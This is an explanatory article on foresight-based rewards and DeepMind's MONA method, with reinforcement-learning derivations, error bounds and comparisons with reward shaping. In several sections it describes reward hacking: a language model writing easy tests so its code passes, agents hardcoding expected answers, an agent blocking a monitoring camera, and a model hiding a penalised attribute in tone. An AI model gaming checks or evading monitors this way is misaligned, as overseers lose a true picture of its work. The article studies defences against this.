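# Foresight-based rewards: training agents on an overseer's forecast of how good an action will prove

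## What a foresight reward is

A foresight reward is a reward given to an AI agent in training for a single action, and its size depends on an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the reward, such as a person, a team or a trained model, and makes the forecast without observing what happens after the action. In most agent training, by contrast, the actual results determine which actions the training strengthens.

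The difference matters for tasks that take many steps. When an agent repairs software or plans a research project, the value of some early actions becomes clear only much later. With foresight rewards, the agent learns what those actions are worth from the overseer's predictions, so the quality of its long-term behaviour depends on how good those predictions are.

### States, rewards and values

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some state *s*, a description of its situation, and takes an action *a*. Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses, and the rule may include chance. After the action come a reward *r*, which is just a number, and a new state, and so on until the episode ends. What the agent should maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step onward:

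Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. All rewards count equally when γ = 1, and only the next reward counts when γ = 0. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to key concepts in reinforcement learning, gives two reasons for discounting. The everyday reason is that cash now is better than cash later, and the mathematical reason is that an infinite sum of undiscounted rewards may not converge to a finite number.

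The state value is the return to expect, on average, from a state if the agent follows the policy π from there on:

Vπ(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The action value is the return to expect if the agent first takes some particular action, which need not be one that π would have chosen, and follows π only afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, a measure of how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state:

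Aπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s)

The action value also splits into two parts, and the whole idea of a foresight reward rests on this split. With *s′* for the state that follows the action,

Qπ(s, a) = E[r + γVπ(s′)]

The immediate reward, *r*, is for what the action achieves at once. The rest is for what the action makes possible afterwards, which an overseer has to forecast.

For example, an agent might face a failed software build, meaning that the automatic process that assembles a program from its source code and checks it has stopped with an error. The agent can patch the symptom, which makes the error go away today, or find the cause, which shows no result today but saves trouble later. In this example, the discount factor is 1, and the later reward arrives after one further step, when the episode ends.

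| Action | Immediate reward | Later reward | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Find the cause | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the state has a value of 4. Patching then has an advantage of −1, and finding the cause has an advantage of +1.

### Where an agent's foresight can come from

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind made foresight rewards a topic of their own by developing Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA (*MONA*, 2025). In a companion post, *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a trained agent can come to take the future into account, which they call "foresight-via-optimization" and "foresight-via-reward".

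Foresight-via-optimization is where reinforcement learning gets most of its power. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to the sum of the rewards that follow it, so in the end the agent settles on

π(s) = argmaxₐ [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)]

where "argmaxₐ" means "the action for which the bracket is largest". An agent that tries both repairs often enough collects totals of 3 and 5, and training pushes it towards finding the cause. Nobody needed to know beforehand that this was the better repair. Nobody needs to understand why it is better, either, and this is what worries the MONA authors.

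In foresight-via-reward, whoever sets the reward uses their own knowledge to judge what an action will be good for, and gives more reward to actions that seem likely to be useful later. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this is not how people do reinforcement learning "properly". The usual advice is to reward the goal and leave the means to the learner, since a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose. But people often build foresight into rewards informally, partly because human knowledge makes it much easier to work out which of many actions deserves the credit.

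To get foresight from the reward alone, one has to switch off the other source. One-step training, also called myopic optimization, does this by reinforcing each action only by its own reward and never by later ones, which amounts to setting γ to 0:

π(s) = argmaxₐ r(s, a)

One-step training is a bad idea when it uses only immediate rewards. The build agent compares an immediate reward of 1 with one of 0 and patches the symptom every time. Chatbots have a similar problem when their training scores one reply at a time. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a known effect in which such systems serve the immediate turn at the expense of the whole conversation.

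### The MONA objective

MONA keeps the one-step training and repairs the reward. To the immediate reward, which Farquhar and colleagues write as rᴵ, the overseer adds an approval term rᴬ, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent learns to pick

π(s) = argmaxₐ [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

In the failing build, if the overseer forecasts correctly, patching scores 1 + 2 = 3 and finding the cause scores 0 + 5 = 5. The agent learns to find the cause, even though training never credits a later reward to the earlier choice. But this result depends on the overseer's forecast. If the overseer had guessed that finding the cause would bring only 2 later, it would have scored 2 against 3 for patching, and training would have taught the agent to patch.

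The overseer can state either the later value itself or its improvement over some standard. The agent's choice stays the same as long as the overseer subtracts the same amount from every action available in that state. If the standard is 3.5, halfway between 2 and 5, the forecasts become −1.5 and +1.5, the totals become −0.5 and 1.5, and finding the cause still leads by 2. The overseer also doesn't have to keep the two terms separate. The MONA paper's experiments with language models used a single score that covered both, and the paper describes the distinction as mainly a conceptual aid.

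This is a safety proposal because rᴬ may not depend on the observed consequences of the action. The overseer judges how good the action seems for the future without checking what happened, but may use almost any other means to reach that judgment. Farquhar and colleagues list the agent's own explanation of why the action is worthwhile, a language model's assessment, a prediction market, and thousands of hours of human research into what the action might lead to. Slow methods are acceptable because the scoring can take place offline, long after the agent has acted, provided the overseer still does not look at the result. The restriction rules out a popular automatic method of producing step-by-step scores, which works them out backwards from how the episode ended.

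Suppose the build agent's overseer waits one step, sees the 2 or the 5, and enters that number as "approval". This is ordinary reinforcement learning, although the formula looks the same as before and the numbers haven't changed. An action will again be rewarded for producing a high number later, even if it does so by cheating.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a 2023 post, described a procedure for the same idea before it had its present name. The agent thinks without access to the internet or people, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. For a small fraction of these proposals, the overseers pause everything, evaluate how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out, and adjust the model accordingly. The adjustment applies only to what the agent did since its previous step. Between audits, the agent can carry out its proposals in the real world, but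 the consequences are never used to train it.

It is not entirely settled how strict the ban has to be. In the comments on the companion post, one of the MONA authors recommends showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the state directly after the action. This seems safe to him and would prevent silly errors, such as an inattentive overseer approving a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the task is to book a table. The cutoff for what the overseer may see therefore lies somewhere between the next screen and the eventual result, depending on how much an agent can do in a single step.

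MONA needs two design choices that are easy to confuse. It judges actions without looking at their outcomes, and it prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. A designer can do either without the other. For example, someone could reward every step with a careful forecast, then use ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of those rewards. The agent would then have a reason to use its early actions to raise later forecasts.

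### Why anyone would give up outcomes

The main reason to discard outcomes, even though they are evidence of how good an action was, is that training relies on measurements of them, and an agent that can take several steps can influence those measurements. A reward hack is behaviour that earns high reward but that the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step when at least two steps are jointly necessary for the high return and no single step is sufficient.

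Their clearest example resembles the failing build. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was given a programming problem in plain English and first wrote ten test cases. Another copy of the model scored these for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. In the second step, the model wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. The measured reward rose while performance on separate, high-quality tests stayed low. One-step training on exactly the same rewards produced a lower measured reward but better programs. It did not reinforce writing easy tests, because the reward for the second step was not used to train the first.

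The researchers arranged the conditions for this demonstration. They told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they say they worked hard to make the hacking easy to observe. However, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) lists as a known failure of current training that coding agents exploit or modify their unit tests when doing so earns reward.

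The research organisation Ought gives another, more practical reason in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*: the outcomes of many important tasks arrive too late to use in training. Nobody can wait thirty years to train an AI policy adviser on the effects of its advice. In such cases, forecasts are the only available signal about long-run effects.

An agent can still game the forecast by making its present action look better than it is. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote code that recognised each test case and returned the expected answer. MONA does not prevent this hack, because it fits into one step. Agents can also game scores from trained models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* reports 2026 experiments in which the score from the reward model (a model that stands in for human ratings) kept climbing while quality on a separate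 evaluation first improved and then fell, both in training on single replies and in training on whole conversations. MONA assumes that people can judge one action more reliably than a long chain of them, and that a hack confined to one step usually does less damage. These assumptions are plausible, but they leave MONA entirely dependent on the quality of the forecast.

### Origins, and three kinds of forecaster

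The idea predates its name. Research in the 2010s found that people who train agents by hand, pressing a button for "good" or "bad", tend to reward what they expect to help later. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed agents", which take whatever action they expect an overseer to rate most highly after thinking it over at length. This proposal already involved a forecast, because an overseer who expects one action to have better consequences than another should rate it higher.

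Process supervision, which rewards the steps of a task instead of its result, came next. Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two approaches on a language task in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022). Rewarding only results produced about the same share of wrong final answers as rewarding steps, and needed less labelling. A year later, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported better performance from rewarding each correct step of reasoning. Process supervision is not quite a foresight reward, since a step in a proof can be correct and lead nowhere. Ought came closer when it sketched an AI business adviser that learns from actions a human supervisor finds good in foresight, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools, rather than from actions that look good in hindsight. Farquhar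 and colleagues then formalized the idea and ran the first systematic experiments on it, which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

Who or what should do the forecasting is left open, and there are three main candidates. People can do it, as in the early hand-trained agents, but their judgments are slow and expensive. An outcome-trained forecaster, a model that has learned to predict value from the recorded results of earlier runs, costs little to run and bases its forecasts on real data. It also comes closest to breaking the ban on using observed consequences, because its training data includes whatever gamed the measurements in those earlier runs. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has begun to test simple forecasters of this kind in a toy environment. Finally, a general-purpose language model can judge a proposed action by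 predicting how well things are likely to go, using what it has learned from text rather than a record of this particular task.

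## How much a forecast can improve an agent, and how accurate it must be

An agent trained on foresight rewards can outperform the expert whose behaviour the forecasts describe, but the improvement is limited, and forecast errors reduce it. Standard results in reinforcement learning show how large the improvement and the loss from forecast errors can be.

### One step of improvement

Every forecast of later value assumes something about who acts next. Finding the cause of a failed build is worth a lot if a competent engineer then uses the finding, and little if nobody does. The behaviour that a forecast assumes will follow the action is the continuation policy, written μ here. Which policy the overseer ought to assume is a separate design question. For now, μ is simply some expert's way of working, and the overseer's forecasts are exact. The approval term is then the expected value of Vμ(s′),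 and with no discounting the agent learns to pick

π(s) = argmaxₐ E[r + Vμ(s′)] = argmaxₐ Qμ(s, a)

So in each state the agent takes the action that would be best if the expert took over immediately afterwards. The standard term for this is policy improvement.

In fact the agent, not the expert, chooses every later action too, so it isn't obvious that its choices as a whole are good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state (their Theorem C.4).

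The proof starts with a single choice. The expert's expected return in a state, Vμ(s), is an average of the action values Qμ(s, a), weighted by how often the expert takes each action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, and the highest of several numbers is at least as large as their average. If the agent makes only the first choice and then hands over to the expert, nothing is lost:

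Vμ(s₁) ≤ E[r₁ + Vμ(s₂)]

The same holds in the next state, so the agent can make that choice too:

Vμ(s₁) ≤ E[r₁ + r₂ + Vμ(s₃)]

Repeating this until the episode ends removes the expert altogether. The right side is then the sum of the rewards the agent collects, which is Vπ(s₁).

If the expert's policy is optimal, the agent's is too (Theorem C.3), because the agent collects at least as much reward as the expert and no policy can collect more than an optimal one. Farquhar and colleagues call this theorem an "existence proof", because it means that good enough feedback would let MONA reach optimal behaviour on every task.

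Both theorems concern the reward as written, which matters when that reward is flawed. If cheating earns the highest reward, the optimal policy cheats, and an exact forecast of that policy's value would teach a MONA agent to cheat too. The overseer therefore has to forecast the value of behaviour that people want.

An agent that imitates the expert perfectly, by contrast, gets only Vμ. Suppose the expert in the failed build tosses a coin to choose between the two repairs. The expert and its imitator both average 4, while the agent trained on forecasts finds the cause every time and gets 5. The expert only needs to recognise the better action, not choose it reliably. With exact forecasts, the agent does strictly better than the expert from at least one state, unless the expert was already optimal. Farquhar and colleagues describe imitation as a "0-step" improvement on the expert and MONA as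 a "1-step" improvement.

A third option for the build agent shows why the improvement stops there. The agent can spend its first step adding detailed logging, for an immediate reward of 0. In the next step, it receives 1 if it ignores the logs and 8 if it uses them to redesign the faulty module. The expert always ignores logs.

| Who the forecast assumes will continue | Patch the symptom | Find the cause | Add logging |
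|---|---|---|---|
| The expert, who ignores logs | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| The trained agent, which uses them | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Training on the first row teaches the agent to find the cause, so it misses the score of 8. The agent would use logs well if it had them, because the redesign then scores 8 against 1, but it never has a reason to create them. If the overseer makes new forecasts that assume the trained agent's behaviour, logging scores 8, and a second round of training teaches the agent to add it.

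Alternating between forecasting and training in this way is an old algorithm called policy iteration. Kakade and Langford (2002) describe it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* as repeating the two steps until the values converge to the optimal ones. A single round is not guaranteed to reach them. Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, point out the same limit in imitation methods that choose actions by an expert's values. The resulting agent is at least as good as the expert but can be far from optimal. Updating the forecast after each round overcomes this limit, but the overseer then needs to know how the newly trained agent behaves, and the easiest way to find out is to watch its results.

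### How errors add up

Real forecasts are never exact. Suppose that every forecast action value, written Q̂(s, a), is within *e* of the true Qμ(s, a). Let *b* be the action with the highest forecast and *a* the action that is really best. Then

Qμ(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − e ≥ Q̂(s, a) − e ≥ Qμ(s, a) − 2e

The agent's choice is at most 2*e* worse than the best action in that state. The gap reaches 2*e* only when the forecast overrates the chosen action by *e* and underrates the best one by *e*.

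To get from one choice to a whole episode, one needs the performance difference lemma, which *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits to Kakade and Langford as one of its first sources. They state it for discounted rewards. For an episode of T steps without discounting, it reads

Vπ(s₁) − Vμ(s₁) = E Σₜ Aμ(sₜ, aₜ)

where *t* runs from 1 to T and the agent's own policy π produces the states and actions. (Values now also depend on how many steps are left, so the state has to include the time.) In words, the difference between two policies over a whole episode is the sum of the advantages of the single actions by which they differ. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that one can read the lemma as a version of credit assignment, the problem of deciding which action deserves the credit for a result.

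By definition, each advantage is the expected value of rₜ + Vμ(sₜ₊₁) − Vμ(sₜ). When the advantages are added up over the episode, the rewards sum to the agent's expected return, Vπ(s₁). Each intermediate Vμ term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. The value after the last step is zero because no rewards remain, so the total is Vπ(s₁) − Vμ(s₁).

The error bound now takes one line. The best action in a state never has a negative advantage, and the agent's choice is within 2*e* of the best, so every term in the sum is at least −2*e*. Hence

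Vπ(s₁) ≥ Vμ(s₁) − 2eT

In a task of 50 steps, an agent trained on forecasts that are off by up to *e* = 0.1 can, in the worst case, score 10 points below the expert policy that the forecasts assume. The result may be better, because the best action has a large positive advantage wherever the expert usually picks a poor one. The agent outperforms the expert overall if these gains average more than 2*e* per step.

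The loss can grow with T, however. For example, an agent might face 50 successive choices, each between two actions whose true values differ by slightly less than 2*e*. If the forecast overrates the worse action by *e* and underrates the better one by *e* every time, the agent gets all 50 choices wrong and loses almost 2*e* on each. Sun and colleagues prove a similar result for discounted tasks by constructing one in which the loss from acting on an imperfect forecast grows in proportion to γ*e*/(1 − γ).

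The best-known bound of this kind comes from Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. It concerns discounted tasks without a fixed end, and it compares the agent with an optimal policy. If the forecast of every state's optimal value is within *e* of the truth, the agent loses at most

2γe / (1 − γ)

For forecasts of action values, the bound is 2*e*/(1 − γ). The numerator has no factor of γ because the error is in the current action's value, not in the discounted value of the next state. For forecasts of state values, Singh and Yee start from the state with the largest loss, L. In that state, the agent loses at most 2γ*e* by choosing the wrong action, then at most L again from the states that follow, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γ*e* + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γ*e*/(1 − γ).

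This agrees closely with 2*e*T, because 1/(1 − γ) acts as the length of the task. With γ = 0.98, that length is 50 and the action-value bound becomes 100*e*, the same as for 50 undiscounted steps. Singh and Yee interpret the result as a loss of about twice the forecast error per step. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for undiscounted tasks of fixed length.

An agent can lose very few points and still fail completely. Singh and Yee give the example of a task whose only aim is to reach a distant goal. With heavy discounting, a policy that reaches the goal can have almost the same value as one that never does, so even a tiny *e* allows the agent to never reach it.

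An overseer can't measure *e* directly, because that would require knowing the true values, but it can check whether the forecasts agree with each other. A state's forecast optimal value should equal the highest expected sum, over the available actions, of the next reward and γ times the forecast for the next state. If the largest disagreement is *d*, every forecast is within *d*/(1 − γ) of the optimal value. With γ = 0.98, disagreements of up to 0.01 guarantee only that the errors are at most 0.5.

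Where the errors occur also matters. In the performance difference lemma, the average is over the states the trained agent visits, so a small average error in those states is enough, and a bad forecast for a situation that never arises does no harm. But training changes which states the agent visits. An overseer who tests forecasts on records of expert behaviour learns little about their accuracy in situations that only the new agent gets into. Kakade and Langford address this by changing the policy gradually. In each round, their agent follows the new choices with a small probability and its old policy otherwise, so it stays mostly in states where the forecasts are already good.

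### Which errors change a choice

The bounds so far treat all errors alike, which makes the accuracy requirement look stricter than it is. Only errors that differ between actions in the same state can do harm, because adding the same amount to the forecast for every action leaves the choice unchanged. An overseer can therefore be far too optimistic about how a project will turn out and still give perfect guidance on what to do next.

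In the original build example, the true values are 3 for patching and 5 for finding the cause. The agent switches to patching only if the forecast overrates the patch, relative to finding the cause, by more than 2. If the forecast overrates the patch by 1.5 and underrates finding the cause by 0.4, the relative error is 1.9, the forecasts are 4.5 and 4.6, and the agent still finds the cause. If those errors are 1.2 and 0.9, the relative error is 2.1, the forecasts are 4.2 and 4.1, and the agent patches. If every forecast is off by less than 1, the agent always finds the cause.

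The action gap is the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand uses it to explain why agents can perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off, as practitioners had often noticed. If the estimates are off by at most *e*, the agent can choose the wrong action only where the gap is at most 2*e*. As the forecasts improve, the agent makes fewer mistakes, and those it still makes lose less value. Farahmand proves that the expected loss is at most proportional to *e* raised to the power 1 + ζ, where ζ is larger when small gaps are rarer. Halving the error therefore cuts the bound to a quarter if ζ is 1, but only to a half in the worst case, where ζ is 0.

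Small gaps are common when an agent acts many times a second, because each action then changes very little. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) suggests that widening the gap may be crucial for such systems, and gives video games as an example. Farquhar and colleagues, however, recommend shrinking the agent's steps until the overseer can evaluate each one accurately. Smaller steps mean more choices to get right, with less usually depending on each, so they make the forecast a better guide only if its errors shrink faster than the gaps do.

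### Relying less on the forecast

Another way to cope with a poor forecast is to have the agent learn from the actual rewards of the next few steps and use the forecast only for what comes after them. The number of these steps is called the optimization horizon. It is 1 in MONA and the whole episode in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Sun and colleagues show that with a horizon of *k* steps, the loss is at most proportional to γᵏ*e*/(1 − γᵏ), where *e* is the forecast's error. For γ = 0.98, this expression equals 49*e* at a horizon of 1, about 9*e* at a horizon of 5, and about 4.5*e* at a horizon of 10. If the forecast of optimal values is perfect, a horizon of 1 is sufficient, as Theorem C.3 also shows.

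A horizon of ten steps also leaves room for a ten-step reward hack. A longer horizon improves the guarantee, but the actual result can get worse. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step decision problem in which an agent with a horizon of 1 happens to take the best path and scores 91, while an agent with a horizon of 2 takes a different path and scores −91. They still consider it a sound rule of thumb that longer horizons make agents more powerful and riskier, but they can't prove it in general.

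### The Camera Dropbox test

Farquhar and colleagues directly measured how forecast quality and horizon interact only in Camera Dropbox, a toy world based on a model that Armstrong published in 2015. The world is a 4-by-4 grid with an agent, two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. An episode lasts at most 50 steps and ends early if the camera detects a box going in.

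The designers want one box in the hole. But the agent can block the camera's view with a box, then put both boxes in the hole and score twice. A separate "ideal" reward, which the agent never receives, gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each additional box.

To simulate an overseer's forecast, Farquhar and colleagues computed the value of every state under the best policy for the ideal reward, then added random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and an adjustable standard deviation. They trained agents for every horizon from 1 to 50 using value iteration, which computes the best choices by working backwards from later states to earlier ones. Each agent could fail the task, do what the designers wanted, or hack.

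With an exact forecast and a horizon of 1, the agent did not learn to hack, but as the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. The noisier the forecast, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. But even with a lot of noise, there was some horizon at which it performed strongly and did not hack at all. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that better foresight helps but that inaccurate foresight can work.

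Much of this is due to the small differences in value between actions. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so a move towards the goal and a move away from it usually differ in value by only 0.02. The largest noise level that Farquhar and colleagues discuss has a standard deviation of 0.9, which is 45 times that difference. If two neighbouring states get independent errors of that size, the forecast ranks them wrongly 49% of the time. To rank them correctly 95% of the time, the standard deviation would have to be below 0.009. A blunder that leaves no usable box lowers the value by about 1, and there even the noisiest forecast is wrong in only 22% of comparisons. The agent can therefore use it to avoid some blunders, but not to find its way across the room. An agent with a longer horizon can plan as far as the actual reward for a box, so it no longer needs the forecast.

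A further experiment set the forecast to zero everywhere. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it avoided reward hacking better than the agent whose forecast had noise of 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues see this as consistent with their view that the short horizon provides safety and the forecast provides competence. It also means that a bad forecast can be worse than none. A likely reason is that a noisy forecast, unlike a zero one, overrates some states by chance, including states with a blocked camera, and an agent that plans several steps ahead will head for them.

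The pattern held when the grid changed. On larger grids, both the intended behaviour and the hack took more steps and needed longer horizons. Another version had four partly see-through boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them, depending on the setup, to block the camera. The horizon could safely be longer when the hack required more boxes. This is hard to use in practice because designers won't know how complicated the simplest hack is.

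Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks in Camera Dropbox, using an exact forecast. In the data they released, which Heath re-examined, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning ended up hacking in 91.5% of episodes and behaving as intended in 7.7%. Agents trained with MONA never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. When training began with an agent that hacked every time, MONA eliminated the hacking in about as many training steps as it took to learn the task from scratch. These are strong results for one-step training, but because the forecast was exact, they can't show how much forecast error the method tolerates.

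The language-model experiments used cruder scores, and Farquhar and colleagues count them as further evidence that foresight needn't be perfect. In one, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its own summaries, and the summary's score did nothing but penalise mentions of the applicant's nationality. The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of that score, so that it rewarded such mentions. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't mention nationality and instead encoded it in the tone of the summary. The researchers suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. If the score had so little influence, the experiment is weak evidence about how good a forecast must be.

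Camera Dropbox has a different weakness: its noise does unusually little harm. Each state's error is independent of the others and as likely to make a hack look bad as good. A human or a trained model tends to misjudge the same kind of action in the same direction, which is much closer to the worst case in the bounds, where every error favours the wrong choice. The simulated overseer also had a complete and correct account of what the designers wanted and a forecast for every state of a tiny world, whereas a real overseer has to judge situations that nobody has seen before. The noise stayed the same whatever the agent did, but a capable agent may learn which actions its overseer overrates. Heath lists correlated errors among the conditions still to test. In his small pilot with forecasters trained on data, the best agent never hacked but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

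## How foresight rewards differ from potential-based reward shaping

Farquhar and colleagues describe MONA's approval term as "a kind of reward shaping". Reward shaping means adding an extra reward to the one that defines a task, usually to help an agent learn faster when the task's own rewards are rare. The best-known version, potential-based shaping, guarantees that the best policy stays the same however bad the extra reward is. Foresight rewards don't have this guarantee, even though the agent can receive the same numbers under both methods.

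### Why shaping leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state. At each step, the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, an agent receives a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and a penalty for moving to one with lower potential. The potential can be a forecast, a distance to the goal or a random number.

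The guarantee comes from adding up these extras over an episode. For three steps, from s₁ to s₄, with later steps discounted as usual, the sum is

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + γ²[γΦ(s₄) − Φ(s₃)] = γ³Φ(s₄) − Φ(s₁)

The potentials in between cancel, just as the value terms do in the performance difference lemma. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₁) is left, which the agent can't influence because the episode has already started in s₁. Every policy's expected return shifts by this same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The same argument applies from any later state, so shaping changes each action value from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and preserves the ranking of actions in each state.

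The condition on the final state matters because no later step can cancel a reward gained there. If an episode can end in two states and one has a potential of 10, the agent gains up to 10 by ending in that one. In tasks that never end, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero as long as the potential is bounded.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result back to Porteus in 1975. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, which is that any extra reward of another form may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, prove that for every non-trivial environment, some extra rewards of another form are also harmless.

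### One number, two training rules

Suppose the potential is the value function of some continuation policy μ. The reward plus the shaping term is then

r + γVμ(s′) − Vμ(s)

and its expected value is the advantage, Aμ(s, a). An overseer who gives exact foresight rewards, measured against the value of the current state, hands out the same number. So nobody could tell from a list of the rewards whether a developer was using shaping or foresight rewards. That depends on the training rule.

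One-step training teaches the agent to pick the action with the highest advantage, which gives the single step of policy improvement described earlier. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the advantages over the episode, which gives Vπ(s₁) − Vμ(s₁). The second term is fixed, so the agent maximises its own actual return, and the forecast doesn't affect which policy is best.

This matters most when the forecast is wrong. In the failing build, the overseer might assign a potential of 6, instead of the correct 2, to the state after patching. The state after finding the cause still has the correct potential of 5, and the starting state has a potential of 4. There is no discounting, and the final state has a potential of zero.

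| Action | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the symptom | 1 + 6 − 4 = 3 | 2 + 0 − 6 = −4 | −1 |
| Find the cause | 0 + 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 + 0 − 5 = 0 | 1 |

One-step training compares the first-step scores, 3 for patching and 1 for finding the cause, so the agent learns to patch. Without the subtracted 4, the scores are 7 and 5, and the agent still learns to patch. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares the totals, −1 and 1, which are the true values of 3 and 5 minus the starting potential of 4, so the agent learns to find the cause.

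The correction happens in the second step, where the agent loses the 4 points by which the overseer overrated the patch. In one-step training the agent also receives that −4, but it is used only to judge the second action, which comes after the patch is in place, so the agent never learns that patching was the mistake, however long it trains.

Many algorithms store an estimate of every action's value and need some number to start from. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner whose starting estimates come from the potential makes the same updates throughout as a learner that receives the shaping rewards. A forecast used as the potential is therefore a first guess that experience gradually overwrites, whereas in one-step training no later reward corrects the forecast.

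The guarantee that keeps a bad forecast from doing harm also means that shaping is not much use against reward hacking. If the overseer in Camera Dropbox realises that blocking the camera is bad and gives every state with a blocked camera a potential of −10, the agent loses 10 when it blocks the camera and gets 10 back when the episode ends, because the final state has a potential of zero. Pushing in two boxes still earns about 2 and pushing in one still earns about 1, so ordinary reinforcement learning still favours the hack. The penalty does work in one-step training, because the later gain of 10 is not credited to the action that blocked the camera.

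### Adding forecasts without subtracting them

A designer who misses this difference might add the forecasts to the reward as plain bonuses, r + V(s′), and train with ordinary reinforcement learning. These bonuses work if the agent maximizes each step's reward alone, but not if it maximizes the sum over the whole episode, even if every forecast is exact.

The first problem is double counting. With no discounting, a reward that arrives at step *k* counts *k* times, once when it arrives and once in the forecast at each of the *k* − 1 steps before it. For example, an agent might either finish a job immediately for a reward of 5 or stall for two steps and then finish it for 4. Finishing immediately scores 5, but stalling scores 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, because the agent collects the forecast of 4 twice before it gets the real reward. Subtracting the current potential at each step removes the duplicates,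 so the comparison is again 5 against 4.

The second problem is that an agent can go round in a loop and collect a reward on every lap. The classic case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where an agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Given an extra reward for progress towards the goal, the agent learned to ride in circles, collecting that reward repeatedly. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), this failure motivated the 1999 result. Human trainers who praise generously can create the same kind of loop.

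An agent can gain reward by riding in circles if it earns more for riding towards the goal than it loses for riding away. Shaping with the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential prevents this. With no discounting, the agent earns 10 for getting ten metres closer and loses 10 for getting ten metres further away, so a full lap earns nothing. When rewards are discounted, the γ in the shaping term keeps circling from being rewarded. Without that term's γ, the agent could gain 10 now and lose 10 one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the loss would count for only 9.8, so the agent would gain 0.2 per lap.

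One-step training gives an agent no incentive to accumulate many small bonuses, because it doesn't sum rewards across steps. The forecasts can still lead the agent in circles. If the overseer's forecast is highest for a state other than the goal, the agent will go to that state and keep returning to it.

### Advice about actions

Shaping has a practical drawback for anyone who wants to use human advice: the potential describes states, while people mostly want to comment on actions. In 2003, Wiewiora and colleagues extended the method to potentials that depend on both:

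F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where *a′* is the agent's next action. The terms cancel as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), and this now differs between actions. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022), in *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, spell out the consequence. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses, and pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the value learned from the shaped rewards.

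In the failing build example, if the overseer's advice is perfect, the potentials are 3 for patching and 5 for finding the cause. The shaped values are then 3 − 3 = 0 and 5 − 5 = 0, so an agent that compares only these has no reason to prefer either repair. Adding the potentials back restores the original values of 3 and 5.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method meant to let an adviser give any reward, such as +1 for every move to the right, without changing the best policy. Their agent learns a potential during training, adjusting it until the difference between successive potentials matches the advice. They claimed that if this potential starts at zero, nothing needs to be added back to recover the best policy.

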